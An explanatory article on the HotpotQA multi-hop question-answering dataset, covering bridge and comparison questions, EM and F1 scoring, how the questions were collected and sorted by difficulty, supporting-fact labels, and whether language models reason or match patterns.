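# Multi-hop questions in HotpotQA, and what comparison questions show about reasoning in language models

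## The task, the two kinds of question, and what counts as reasoning

HotpotQA is a dataset of 112,779 questions with short answers that tests whether a computer program can combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. Yang, Qi and colleagues introduced it in *HotpotQA* (2018) because the large question-answering datasets of the time rarely required this. A reader could usually answer their questions from a single passage, often a single sentence. Researchers still use HotpotQA to test new systems, which are now mostly language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that answer a question by predicting what text should come next.

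In question answering, a program receives a question and some passages and has to return the answer. In HotpotQA the answer is either a short stretch of words from the passages or a plain yes or no. The dataset stands out for the number of passages a reader needs. One example on the HotpotQA website is "In which city was Facebook launched?" When the example was written, Wikipedia's article on Facebook did not contain the answer. A reader could learn from the article on Mark Zuckerberg that he and his co-founders launched the site from Harvard University, and from the article on Harvard that the university is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Finding a needed fact in one document is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. A multi-hop question takes two or more hops.

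Paid online workers wrote the HotpotQA questions while looking at the opening paragraphs of two articles. Those two are the question's gold paragraphs. What else the program gets to see depends on the test:

- In the distractor setting it gets ten paragraphs in shuffled order: the two gold ones and eight distractors, irrelevant paragraphs that a search program picked because their wording overlaps with the question's.
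- In the full wiki setting it has to find what it needs among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

Later researchers added a third condition, closed-book answering, in which a model gets no documents and must rely on what it learned in training. Closed-book answering and reading are not cleanly separate, because most large language models have trained on Wikipedia. A model in the distractor setting may already have trained on both gold paragraphs, so a right answer could come from the supplied paragraphs or from memory.

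### How a computer scores an answer

HotpotQA borrows its two answer scores from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier dataset in which each question comes with one paragraph. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers that are identical to the reference answer. The F1 score gives credit for partial overlap. The scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first puts both answers into lower case and strips out punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then counts the words that the two have in common. Precision, $P$, is that count divided by the number of words in the program's answer; recall, $R$, is the count divided by the number of words in the reference; and

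$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a program answers "monsoon trough". Scoring ignores the article "the", so the reference has four words. Both of the program's words are among them, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.67. Exact match (EM) is 0. Researchers report the average of each score over all questions, multiplied by 100. The example comes from SQuAD, where people answering the questions reached only 77.0 EM but 86.8 F1, mostly because one person included a phrase that another left out.

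The script scores yes/no questions more harshly. It gives zero on both scores unless the whole answer, after the clean-up, is the single word "yes" or "no", so "Yes, both bands had three members" earns nothing. This was harmless in 2018, when systems chose between "yes", "no" and a stretch of text. Language models answer in sentences, so researchers now have to extract the final answer before they score it, and the result depends on how they do it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) covers 29 models on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. (A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.) In one condition, where the models had to put the answer in a marked box, 5.5% of outputs copied the instruction's placeholder text, usually after giving an answer, and another 20.1% had no usable box. Strict exact match counts both groups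 as wrong. The scoring method has hardly changed. *BOS Summary* (2026), for example, sets out the same clean-up and F1 formula for a different dataset.

### Two shapes of question

Most HotpotQA questions are bridge questions, such as "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" The Diamond Head Classic is a college basketball tournament. From the paragraph on the tournament, a reader learns that the MVP (most valuable player) was Buddy Hield. The paragraph on Hield describes him as a professional player for the Sacramento Kings, which is the answer. Hield is the bridge entity. The question doesn't name him, so the reader has to identify him before looking up his team.

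The rest are comparison questions, which name two things and ask how they compare on some shared property. "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" is one. The paragraph on LostAlone, a British rock band, lists three members. The paragraph on Guster, an American one, lists three founding members. Three equals three, so the answer is yes. (The count for Guster rests on taking its founders for its membership, which a fussier reader might not accept.)

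The facts hang together differently in the two cases:

```
Bridge
  2015 Diamond Head Classic --> Buddy Hield --> Sacramento Kings

Comparison
  LostAlone --> 3 members --+
                            +--> same number? --> yes
  Guster -----> 3 members --+
```

Written as functions, the bridge answer is team(MVP(tournament)). The second lookup needs the result of the first, so they must be done in order. The comparison answer is same(members(LostAlone), members(Guster)). These lookups are independent, so they can be done in either order or at the same time, and their results are combined only in the final operation. Here that operation tests equality, while in other comparison questions it finds the earlier date or the larger number.

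This difference shows up in scores. The 2018 system built by Yang and colleagues had an F1 on bridge questions of 59.09 in the distractor setting and 30.42 in the full wiki setting. On comparison questions, its F1 fell only from 55.05 to 50.70. They say this is because a comparison question usually names both things, so a search program can find both paragraphs directly, whereas nothing in the Diamond Head question would lead a search to Hield's page. The gap between the settings has since narrowed. The best overall answer F1 on the HotpotQA leaderboard is 85.04 in the distractor setting and 80.52 in full wiki.

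*Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (2022) describes a method that splits the supplied documents into groups, which the model processes separately before it answers. Compared with reading the documents together, this raised exact match on comparison questions from 15.3 to 21.5 in one model and from 20.9 to 28.7 in a larger one. On bridge questions, it lowered exact match from 21.6 to 16.5 and from 27.1 to 24.0. These results are also what we would expect if a comparison question requires extracting two facts separately and a bridge question requires reading one document in light of another, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, both with low scores.

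The Hield example also shows that closed-book models can lose points on an old dataset because its answers are out of date. The questions are based on a copy of Wikipedia from October 2017. Hield left Sacramento in 2022, has changed teams several times, and has played for the Chicago Bulls since September 2026. A model that answers "Chicago Bulls" from up-to-date knowledge scores zero even though its answer is now correct.

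### Reasoning and pattern-matching

Comparison questions are useful in the dispute over whether language models reason or only match patterns, provided those terms are defined so that experiments can test them. Here, a model reasons if its answer depends on the two facts and on the operation that joins them. It matches patterns if its answer follows cues that are only correlated with the right answer, such as the fame of one of the things named, or an opening like "Did both" that it habitually answers with yes.

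"Depends" means that the answer would change, in the right way, if one of these ingredients changed. Take the two bands, and imagine editing their paragraphs or the question:

| Members of LostAlone | Members of Guster | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Did they have the same number? | yes |
| 3 | 4 | Did they have the same number? | no |
| 4 | 4 | Did they have the same number? | yes |
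| 3 | 3 | Did LostAlone have more? | no |

A model that always says yes gets half of these right. A model that reads only the LostAlone paragraph has the same information in the top two rows, so it must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. A model that reads both paragraphs but ignores what the question asks about them will get the last row wrong. To get every row right without luck, a model has to use both paragraphs and what the question asks about them. A bridge question joins its two lookups by substitution, so the model has to put the result of one into the other. If the tournament's MVP had been somebody else, the answer should be that player's team.

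This working definition is about behaviour. It leaves open whether the model understands anything or goes through steps like a person's.

It also means that a right answer alone doesn't show how a model reached it. The always-yes model and the careful one give the same answer to the original LostAlone question, and a random yes-or-no guess would match it half the time. Bridge questions are harder to guess, but a model can still answer them correctly without following the intended steps. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question asking for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese reserve protects. The intended route uses the paragraph on the reserve to identify the animal as the bonobo, then the paragraph on the bonobo to find its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one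 of the ten supplied paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can find the answer there without using the paragraph on the reserve.

The published definition closest to the working definition comes from Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* They require, as a minimum, that information from at least one fact affect how the model selects and uses another, and they admit that what counts as a "meaningful synthesis" of facts beyond that minimum is partly subjective. Their condition suits bridge questions better than comparison questions, because a good reader looks up LostAlone without any reference to Guster. Counting independent lookups against a model would penalize the sensible way of answering. The working definition therefore explicitly mentions the operation, which is the step that joins the facts in a comparison.

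*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for reasoning by distinguishing it from two other ways a model can get an answer right. It defines memorization as near-verbatim reproduction of text the model has already seen, and comprehension as a learned association that still holds when the text is reworded. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found. By that standard a comparison question hardly tests reasoning, because the whole plan (look up one fact, look up the other, compare them) is clear from the question before the search begins. The criticism is fair, but comparison questions are still useful as a minimum test, since a model whose answer ignores one of the two facts has failed at something much easier than open-ended search.

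Another objection is that the contrast itself is misconceived. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with a model's position depending on the structure of its training text and how clear the next step is. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) go further and doubt that people differ much from models. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios, some of which differed by a single word. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer, and both people and models say so. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both often got this wrong. People averaged 71% over all the scenarios, below DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%.

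Their result is a good reason not to define reasoning as whatever people do, and the working definition avoids this. Someone who says that the soup on the table gets warmer has followed the cue of the stove and ignored where the soup is, which is pattern-matching whether a person or a machine does it. The definition also doesn't need a sharp boundary. A model can depend on both facts for some questions and not for others, so it is useful to measure how often it depends on both.

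Researchers have four main ways to tell the two apart when the answers agree. The first is to delete one gold paragraph and see whether the model still gets the answer. Trivedi and colleagues point out that a model may pass this test legitimately, by already knowing the missing fact and combining it with the other. The second is to change a fact and see whether the answer changes with it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), for example, reports that models that had to answer edited problems without writing a new reasoning trace still gave the answer to the unedited version about 30% of the time. The third is to ask whether A is older than B and then whether B is older than A, since a model that says yes to both cannot be comparing ages. This works only for comparisons with a direction, because swapping LostAlone and Guster in a question about equal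 numbers does not change the correct answer. The fourth is to look inside the model, which requires access to its internals. Studdiford and Lupyan did this by locating the artificial neurons that respond to a scenario's particular content, disturbing them, and measuring how the answers shifted.

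## How the questions were written and sorted

Workers wrote the HotpotQA questions from pairs of articles that a program had picked, and Yang and colleagues then chose which questions to use as tests. Both steps limit what the dataset can measure and how much a right answer can show.

### What earlier datasets lacked

In 2018, Yang and colleagues argued that SQuAD questions can usually be answered by matching them to a single sentence in the supplied paragraph. TriviaQA and SearchQA supply several documents per question, but their makers started with existing questions and answers, then searched for documents to go with them. Because the questions weren't written with particular documents in mind, nothing ensured that a reader would need more than one. According to Yang and colleagues, a few neighbouring sentences in one paragraph were usually enough.

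The questions in QAngaroo and ComplexWebQuestions were meant to be multi-hop. They were generated from a knowledge base, a database that stores facts in a fixed form, such as (Harvard University, located in, Cambridge). Joining two entries that share a term automatically yields a two-hop question. But such questions can cover only the relations in the database, which limits their variety. Knowledge bases also have gaps, so a fact that takes two entries to reach in the database may appear in a single sentence of some article. Anyone who reads that article can then answer the question in one hop.

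None of these datasets recorded which sentences support an answer. Yang and colleagues wanted this information as well, so they asked their workers to mark the sentences they had used.

### Pairing the articles

Yang and colleagues wanted people to write questions in their own words. In a pilot study, they gave workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but this went badly because workers couldn't ask a meaningful question that connected the paragraphs in most sets. So they wrote a program to choose pairs of paragraphs that were likely to have something in common.

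For bridge questions, the program used the links between Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues drew an arrow from article *a* to article *b* wherever the introduction of *a* links to *b*. (A note on the HotpotQA website corrects an earlier description and defines the introduction as the first paragraph with more than 50 characters, not counting link markup.) A link usually reflects some relation between the two subjects, so a worker who sees the introductions for Radiohead and its singer, Thom Yorke, can ask "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The bridge entity is the subject of *b*, in this case Yorke.

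Some pages make poor bridge entities. Many articles link to a country but have little else in common with it, and workers struggled to write questions about highly technical subjects such as IPv4, an internet protocol. Yang and colleagues therefore restricted the bridge entities to pages in 591 categories, which they curated from Wikipedia's lists of popular pages. To test a category, they sampled linked pairs from it and checked by hand whether someone could ask a multi-hop question about them. Using popular pages probably makes the questions easier to answer from memory, since a language model is more likely to have learned facts about well-known people and bands than about obscure ones.

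Wikipedia pages about two things worth comparing often don't link to each other, so for comparison questions Yang and colleagues used lists instead of links. They compiled 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, from a Wikipedia page called "List of lists of lists". The program picked a list, with longer lists more likely to be picked, and then picked two things from it at random.

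A random draw decided which kind of question each worker would write:

```
75%  bridge:      pick a page b from the curated set,
                  then a page a that links to b
25%  comparison:  pick a list, then two things on it
                    half the time:  write a yes/no question
                    half the time:  write a question whose answer
                                    is a stretch of text
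```

The program gave every curated page the same chance of being selected, however many articles linked to it.

Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions in a chat-like interface that gave them hints. They had to use complete names, which keeps most questions clear even when a system must search all of Wikipedia. A program also checked that each answer covered whole words of the text. After every 200 examples, Yang and colleagues paid a bonus to the workers who had written the most questions. They paid another bonus based on how many questions a worker wrote per hour. Both bonuses rewarded volume, which may partly explain why some workers wrote questions that a single article can answer.

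### Why some comparisons ask for yes or no

While designing the dataset, Yang and colleagues noticed that some comparison questions can be answered from only one of the two articles. For example, Iron Maiden is British and AC/DC is Australian. The question "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" implies that only one of them is British, so a reader who has seen only the Iron Maiden article can answer it. To answer "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?", the reader needs to know where both bands come from. Yang and colleagues introduced yes/no questions for this reason, and to add variety. A typical one, in the copy of the development set on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, is "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?"

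The rule covered only half of the comparisons, and workers kept writing the flawed kind in the other half. One development question asks which film Buena Vista Distribution released on July 31, 1974, *The Bears and I* or *Oceans*. The introduction to the Wikipedia article on *The Bears and I* gives that date and distributor. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) describes a system that could vary how many paragraphs it read, and for this question it read only that introduction.

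Yes/no questions also turned out rarer than planned. The same paper counts 5,918 bridge and 1,487 comparison questions in the development set, so comparisons make up 20% of it instead of the planned 25%. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) removes the yes/no questions from the same set, which leaves 6,947 of 7,405. The 458 removed questions are about 31% of the comparisons, if all of them are comparisons, while the sampling rule called for half. The later sorting by difficulty could have removed some yes/no questions, but the shortfall seems to predate it. Yang and colleagues found 6 yes/no answers among 100 questions from the dataset, while the rule would predict 12 or 13.

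### Easy, medium and hard

Yang and colleagues ended up with 112,779 valid questions, which they sorted by difficulty and then divided between training and testing:

| Part | Questions | What it holds | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| train-easy | 18,089 | mostly single-hop questions | training |
| train-medium | 56,814 | multi-hop questions that a 2018 model answered confidently | training |
| train-hard | 15,661 | the remaining questions, divided at random among this row and the three below | training |
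| dev | 7,405 | hard questions | development |
| test-distractor | 7,405 | hard questions | test, distractor setting |
| test-fullwiki | 7,405 | hard questions | test, full wiki setting |

(Researchers use a development set to check a system while they are still working on it. The answers to the test questions stay secret.)

To find the easy questions, the HotpotQA team read roughly three to ten from each of the most productive workers, who together had written more than 70% of the data. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample needed only one of the two paragraphs, all of that worker's questions went into train-easy. This takes little reading, but it can misclassify questions in both directions. A sound two-hop question by a careless worker goes into train-easy, while a single-hop question by a careful worker, or by anyone outside the most productive group, stays out of it.

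Yang and colleagues sorted the remaining questions using three-fold cross-validation. They trained a model on two thirds of the questions and tested it on the other third, repeating this until every question had been tested on a model that had not trained on it. The model's loss on a question is low when it gives the reference answer a high probability. Questions with a loss below a threshold became train-medium, and the others became the hard questions.

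Yang and colleagues report that the models answered 60% of the remaining questions correctly with high confidence. That is exactly 56,814 of the 94,690 questions left after the easy ones were removed, and such a round figure suggests that they set the threshold to produce it. If so, "hard" means the 40% of questions on which the 2018 models did worst, and there would have been a hardest 40% however good the models were.

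Yang and colleagues kept the easy questions in the training set because these questions improved the baseline's performance. In a test without the supporting-fact labels, the baseline's F1 fell from 56.19 to 55.12 when they left out train-easy, and to 43.61 when they also left out train-medium. About a fifth of the full training set therefore comes from a group that Yang and colleagues regarded as mostly single-hop.

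The released files differ slightly from the published description. The Hugging Face dataset card for *hotpot qa* lists 90,447 training questions, 117 fewer than the total of the three training parts. In *XHotpotQA*, Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026) translated train-hard and the development set into a mixture of 24 languages and audited both. In the development set, they found 60 questions with fewer than ten paragraphs and one supporting-fact label that points to sentence 902 of a much shorter paragraph. Such errors are too few to noticeably change an average score.

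### What the selection guarantees

The sorting selected development and test questions that gave one kind of model trouble in 2018, but the model didn't necessarily get them wrong. A question also counted as hard if the model answered it correctly with low confidence. The baseline that Yang and colleagues trained afterwards matched the reference answer exactly on 44.44% of the development set in the distractor setting.

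A question labeled hard may still take only one hop, because a model can also struggle with an unusual phrase or a long answer. Yang and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the development and test questions need only one of the two paragraphs, and Min and colleagues later estimated a far higher share.

Some questions are hard because they are faulty. If a question is ambiguous, or has several good answers but the dataset records only one, a capable model will often give the reference answer a low probability, and the question passes the filter as hard. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 250 HotpotQA questions to several leading models and inspected by hand each question that at least one model got wrong. They threw out 66 as badly written or too open-ended. The version now on Hugging Face leaves out 67 and changes the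 accepted answers for 89 others. Most of those changes add acceptable answers, since the researchers found only 6 questions whose recorded answer was wrong. Because they sampled only hard questions, their count can't show whether the filter raised the share of faulty ones. *A$^2$Search* (2025) reports a lower figure, with valid alternative answers for 11.1% of HotpotQA questions, but a program made that judgment from the outputs of five models.

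Yang and colleagues' data suggest that the recorded answers accounted for much of the difficulty even for the 2018 system. To measure human performance, they took 1,000 development and test questions and asked at least three more workers to answer each. They scored each answer against the new answer that matched it best. On this sample their baseline reached 60.88 EM, over 16 points more than on the whole development set, where each question had a single reference answer. The extra answers are the most likely reason, because a random sample of 1,000 questions is unlikely to differ that much by chance.

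The filter also changed the mixture of questions. When Yang and colleagues checked samples by hand, they found about the same share of multi-hop questions in train-medium (93.3%) as in the development set (92.0%). But questions that identify the answer by several properties, such as "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?", made up 32.0% of train-medium and only 15.0% of the development set. The 2018 models could already answer many of these questions, so the filter removed them from the test. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that choosing the items a model fails can remove whole skills that the model already has from a test, and that it doesn't make the remaining items a valid test.

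Which questions count as hard also depends on the model that does the filtering. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) applied a similar filter to other datasets with models of different strengths. On two of them, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, fewer questions survived as the filtering model got stronger. If a newer model did the filtering, many of the questions HotpotQA labels hard would presumably lose that label. The label also reflects the difficulty of reading the paragraphs more than the difficulty of finding them. For train-medium questions, the gold paragraphs ranked about as low in search results (288th on average) as they did for the development set (304th) or the test set (286th), so medium questions make the search little easier for a system that must find its own paragraphs.

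### What kinds of question came out

HotpotQA labels each question only as bridge or comparison. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019) points out that the label records how a worker came to write the question, which does not always match the reasoning needed to answer it. To find out what reasoning the questions need, Yang and colleagues sorted 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand, and another 100 from train-medium and train-hard combined.

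| What the question requires | Development and test | Training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: identify the bridge entity, then look up a fact about it | 42% | 38% | The team of the tournament's MVP, Buddy Hield |
| Comparison of two things | 27% | 20% | Whether LostAlone and Guster had equally many members |
| Several properties at once | 15% | 29% | The former Pittsburgh Pirate with the nickname "The Cobra" |
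| A property of a named thing, by way of a bridge entity | 6% | 2% | The city of a Marine unit, found through the air station where it is based |
| Other, with more than two supporting facts | 2% | 7% | The other towns that merged into the ward from which a Japanese camera chain took its name |
| Only one paragraph | 6% | 2% | |
| Unanswerable | 2% | 2% | |

The Marine unit question shows why the fourth row is separate from the first. The Hield question is about the bridge entity. The Marine question names its subject, the unit, and the bridge entity (the air station) only helps to locate it.

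Samples of 100 are small. Chain questions make up 42% of the sample, with a 95% range of about 33% to 52%, and single-paragraph questions make up 6%, with a range of 3% to 12%. Only the figure for comparison questions can be checked against a full count. They make up 27% of the sample and 20% of the development set, which is just inside the sample's range of 19% to 36%. The people who built the dataset also classified the sampled questions.

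Later papers have nevertheless applied the sample's percentages to the whole dataset. *HopWeaver* (2025), which presents a method for generating multi-hop questions, lists HotpotQA's 112,779 questions as 42% bridge, 27% comparison and 15% intersection, its name for questions with several properties. Those percentages come from the sample of 100 hard questions. In the training data, which makes up four fifths of the total, the hand count found almost twice as many questions with several properties and fewer comparisons.

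The table has no questions that combine a bridge step with a comparison. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) describes a later dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, that includes such questions, for example which of two films has the older director. A reader must find each director and then compare their birth dates, which can take four articles. HotpotQA's workers were shown two article introductions, so they had little chance to write a question like that.

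### How the 2018 baseline did on each kind

Yang and colleagues tested a baseline for comparison with later systems. They adapted a neural network of the kind that did best on SQuAD at the time. Present systems score far higher on the development set.

| Kind of question | EM, distractor | EM, full wiki | F1, distractor | F1, full wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 43.41 | 19.76 | 59.09 | 30.42 |
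| Comparison | 48.55 | 43.87 | 55.05 | 50.70 |

In the distractor setting, the baseline's F1 was lower on comparison questions than on bridge questions, and Yang and colleagues suggested that comparison questions, a new type, might need better network designs. But the baseline's exact match (EM) score was five points higher on comparison questions. Bridge answers are often long phrases that a system can get partly right, which makes F1 almost 16 points higher than EM. Comparison answers are often "yes", "no" or one of two names, so partial credit is rare and F1 is only 6.5 points higher than EM. The baseline's results therefore don't settle which kind of question was harder to understand.

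Picking at random between two candidate answers would score about 50, and the baseline's exact match on comparison questions was 48.55. But not all comparison questions offer two candidates. One in the training data on Hugging Face asks which occupation the astronomers Al-Battani and Ibn al-Shatir had in common, with no pair to choose from. The score therefore doesn't prove that the baseline was guessing, but it isn't evidence that the baseline compared anything.

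In the full wiki setting, comparison questions held up much better because they name both things, and the search program's scoring shows why a name helps so much. The program scored paragraphs by the words and word pairs they share with the question, and gave more weight to rare ones. In the standard form of this method, called TF-IDF, the weight of a word in a paragraph is

$$\text{tf} \times \log\frac{N}{n},$$

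where tf is how often the word occurs in the paragraph, $N$ is the number of paragraphs, and $n$ is the number that contain the word. With five million paragraphs, a band's name that occurs in two of them has a logarithm of about 14.7, while a word that occurs in a million of them has one of about 1.6. A Wikipedia introduction nearly always contains its subject's name, so the names "LostAlone" and "Guster" carry enough weight to bring up both articles. The only words in the Diamond Head question that could point to Hield's article, such as "team" and "player", are common ones that fit thousands of basketball players.

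*Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* reports that the twenty best word matches included both gold paragraphs for only 35.1% of the development questions. Searching the links in those twenty paragraphs as well raised the share to 75.4%, which makes sense because bridge questions were built from links. Stronger systems from 2019 still found both gold paragraphs more often for comparison questions than for bridge questions. Semantic Retrieval did so for 90.6% of comparison questions and 57.2% of bridge questions, and Cognitive Graph for 81.6% and 51.8%.

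## Supporting facts: what was marked and how it is scored

Yang and colleagues define supporting facts as the sentences that each worker marked as determining the answer. Their example uses two paragraphs, one on the album *Return to Olympus* and one on the band Mother Love Bone. The question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple".

| No. | Paragraph | What the sentence tells the reader | Marked |
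|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Return to Olympus* | It is the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun | yes |
| 2 | *Return to Olympus* | It came out after the band broke up and its singer Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone, died in 1990 | yes |
| 3 | *Return to Olympus* | Stone Gossard compiled the songs and released them on his own label | no |
| 4 | Mother Love Bone | The band formed in Seattle in 1987 | yes |
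| 5 | Mother Love Bone | It was active until 1990 | no |
| 6 | Mother Love Bone | Its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped it to the top of the Seattle scene | yes |
| 7 | Mother Love Bone | Wood died days before the planned release of its first album, "Apple" | yes |
| 8 | Mother Love Bone | The album came out a few months later | no |

Sentence 7 identifies the member as Wood, and sentence 6 gives his full name. Sentence 2 links Andrew Wood to an earlier band, which sentence 1 names as Malfunkshun. Sentence 4 adds little except that Mother Love Bone was a band.

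Five marked sentences is more than usual. *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021) reports that, in the training set, 70.4% of questions have exactly two, and 60.0% of all supporting facts are the first sentence of their paragraph. This is unsurprising, since a Wikipedia article usually opens by stating what its subject is, but it makes the marked sentences easier to guess. Every question has marked sentences in both gold paragraphs, so the remaining 29.6% of questions must have at least three each, and the average is at least 2.3. Someone who had the two gold paragraphs and always chose the first sentence of each would therefore find 60% of the marked sentences, and at least 69% of those choices would be right.

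### What the labels were for

Yang and colleagues wanted the labels for training systems and for checking their explanations. A system trained only on questions and answers gets no information about which part of the text led to the answer, and it may learn to find answers in some unintended way. The labels show it where to look. A system could also return the sentences behind its answer, and researchers could compare them with those the worker marked.

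To use the labels in training, they added a sentence classifier to their 2018 baseline. The network turns each word of the text into a list of numbers that reflects the word's context. For each sentence, the classifier takes the lists for the first and last words and computes a probability, $p$, that the sentence is a supporting fact. Its loss for that sentence is

$$-\left[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\right],$$

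where $y$ is 1 if the worker marked the sentence and 0 otherwise. If the worker marked a sentence and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at 0.1, it is about 2.3. The network trained on this task and on answering at the same time, with the two tasks sharing its lower layers. Learning to spot useful sentences could therefore improve the layers that answering relies on, but nothing forced the network to take its answer from the sentences the classifier chose.

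They then measured how much the labels helped on the development set in the distractor setting:

| What the baseline had | Answer EM | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten paragraphs, training without the labels | 42.79 | 56.19 |
| Ten paragraphs, training with the labels | 44.44 | 58.28 |
| Only the two gold paragraphs | 48.38 | 63.58 |
| Only the marked sentences | 51.95 | 66.98 |

Training with the labels added about 2 points of F1. When the baseline received only the marked sentences, it scored almost 11 points higher than the version trained without labels, and Yang and colleagues concluded that their way of using the labels was probably far from the best. Much of the gain came from having fewer paragraphs to search. Removing the eight distractors raised F1 by 5.3 points, and cutting the gold paragraphs down to the marked sentences added another 3.4.

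Given only the marked sentences, the baseline still matched the reference answer exactly on barely half the questions. Some of its other answers were good but differed from the single reference. The rest must be failures to combine the sentences or to pick the right words from them, because the baseline no longer had to find the relevant sentences.

Researchers still train systems on these labels. *CURATOR* (2026), for example, uses them to teach a model which sentences to pass to a question-answering system.

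### Scoring the answer and the sentences together

A program can be scored on the sentences it chooses as supporting facts in the same way as on its answer. Precision is the share of the chosen sentences that the worker marked, and recall is the share of the marked sentences that the program chose. For exact match, the scoring script, *hotpot evaluate v1*, gives 1 only if the program chose every marked sentence and no others.

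Yang and colleagues also defined joint scores, which reward a program for getting both parts right on the same question. They multiply the two precisions and the two recalls:

$$P_{\text{joint}} = P_{\text{ans}}P_{\text{sup}}, \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = R_{\text{ans}}R_{\text{sup}}, \qquad F_{1,\text{joint}} = \frac{2P_{\text{joint}}R_{\text{joint}}}{P_{\text{joint}}+R_{\text{joint}}}.$$

Joint exact match is 1 if both the answer and the set of sentences match exactly, and 0 otherwise.

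Suppose a program answers the Mother Love Bone question with "the band Malfunkshun" and chooses sentences 2, 6, 7 and 8. The script ignores "the", and one of the two remaining words is in the reference answer. Three of the program's four sentences are among the five the worker marked.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Sentences | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0 |
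| Joint | 0.375 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0 |

The joint F1 of 0.46 is well below either separate score. If the answer shares no word with the reference, joint F1 is 0, even if the supporting sentences are all correct. The script computes joint scores for each question before averaging, so a system's average answer and sentence scores aren't enough to calculate its joint score.

On yes/no comparison questions, a right answer has precision and recall of 1, so joint F1 equals the F1 for the supporting sentences. A wrong answer gives a joint F1 of 0. Asked whether LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, a program that chose the two sentences listing the members and always answered "yes" would get full joint marks without counting anybody. The joint score penalizes a program that guesses without finding the facts, but not one that finds them and then guesses correctly.

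The baseline's joint scores on the development set were 40.86 F1 and 11.56 EM in the distractor setting, and 17.73 F1 and 2.54 EM in full wiki. The EM figures also show that its answers were only loosely related to the sentences it selected. In the distractor setting, it selected exactly the marked sentences for 26% of the questions it answered with an exact match, and for 19% of the others. The difference should be larger for a program that depended heavily on those sentences, although the strict scoring hides some of it.

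### How far people agree on the sentences

To measure human performance, extra workers answered 1,000 of the questions and marked the supporting facts. For each question, Yang and colleagues scored the sentences the original worker had marked against whichever new set gave the highest F1. The table gives the baseline's results on the same questions.

| | Answer F1 | Sentence F1 | Sentence EM | Joint F1 |
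|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original worker | 91.40 | 90.04 | 61.50 | 82.55 |
| Baseline, gold paragraphs only | 74.67 | 90.41 | 59.76 | 68.15 |
| Baseline, with distractors | 68.99 | 74.67 | 30.99 | 52.37 |

An exact match of 61.50 means that for 38.5% of the questions, the original worker's set of sentences matched none of the others. The differences were mostly small, since F1 was 90.04. In the Mother Love Bone example, one worker might include sentence 4 while another leaves it out. Yang and colleagues suggest that marking sentences is inherently more subjective than answering.

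When given the gold paragraphs, the 2018 baseline was as good as the original worker at choosing sentences but almost 17 points behind on answers. Choosing sentences within the right paragraphs was evidently the easier task, and a high score on it is weak evidence that a system can answer the question.

The ordinary development set has only one reference set per question, so a person would probably score below 61.50 EM there. Later systems soon reached about that level. Groeneveld and colleagues' 2020 system, described below, got 60.72 EM and 86.97 F1. Above that, a system may improve partly by learning the workers' habits, such as how much background they tended to include.

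Researchers disagree about how accurate the labels are. Yang and colleagues call them high quality because, in the few examples they printed to illustrate the types of reasoning, the sentences workers marked matched the needed text exactly. Trivedi and colleagues needed to delete supporting facts to build a harder version of the dataset, but they found the sentence labels too noisy and deleted whole paragraphs instead.

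### What the marked sentences leave out

The labels are an unordered set of sentences. They don't record which of the five sentences about Wood a reader needs first, or what the reader takes from each. *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) makes this point with the same example. Sentence 1 contains two facts, that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band. Only the second matters to the question, but a system can choose the sentence because of the first.

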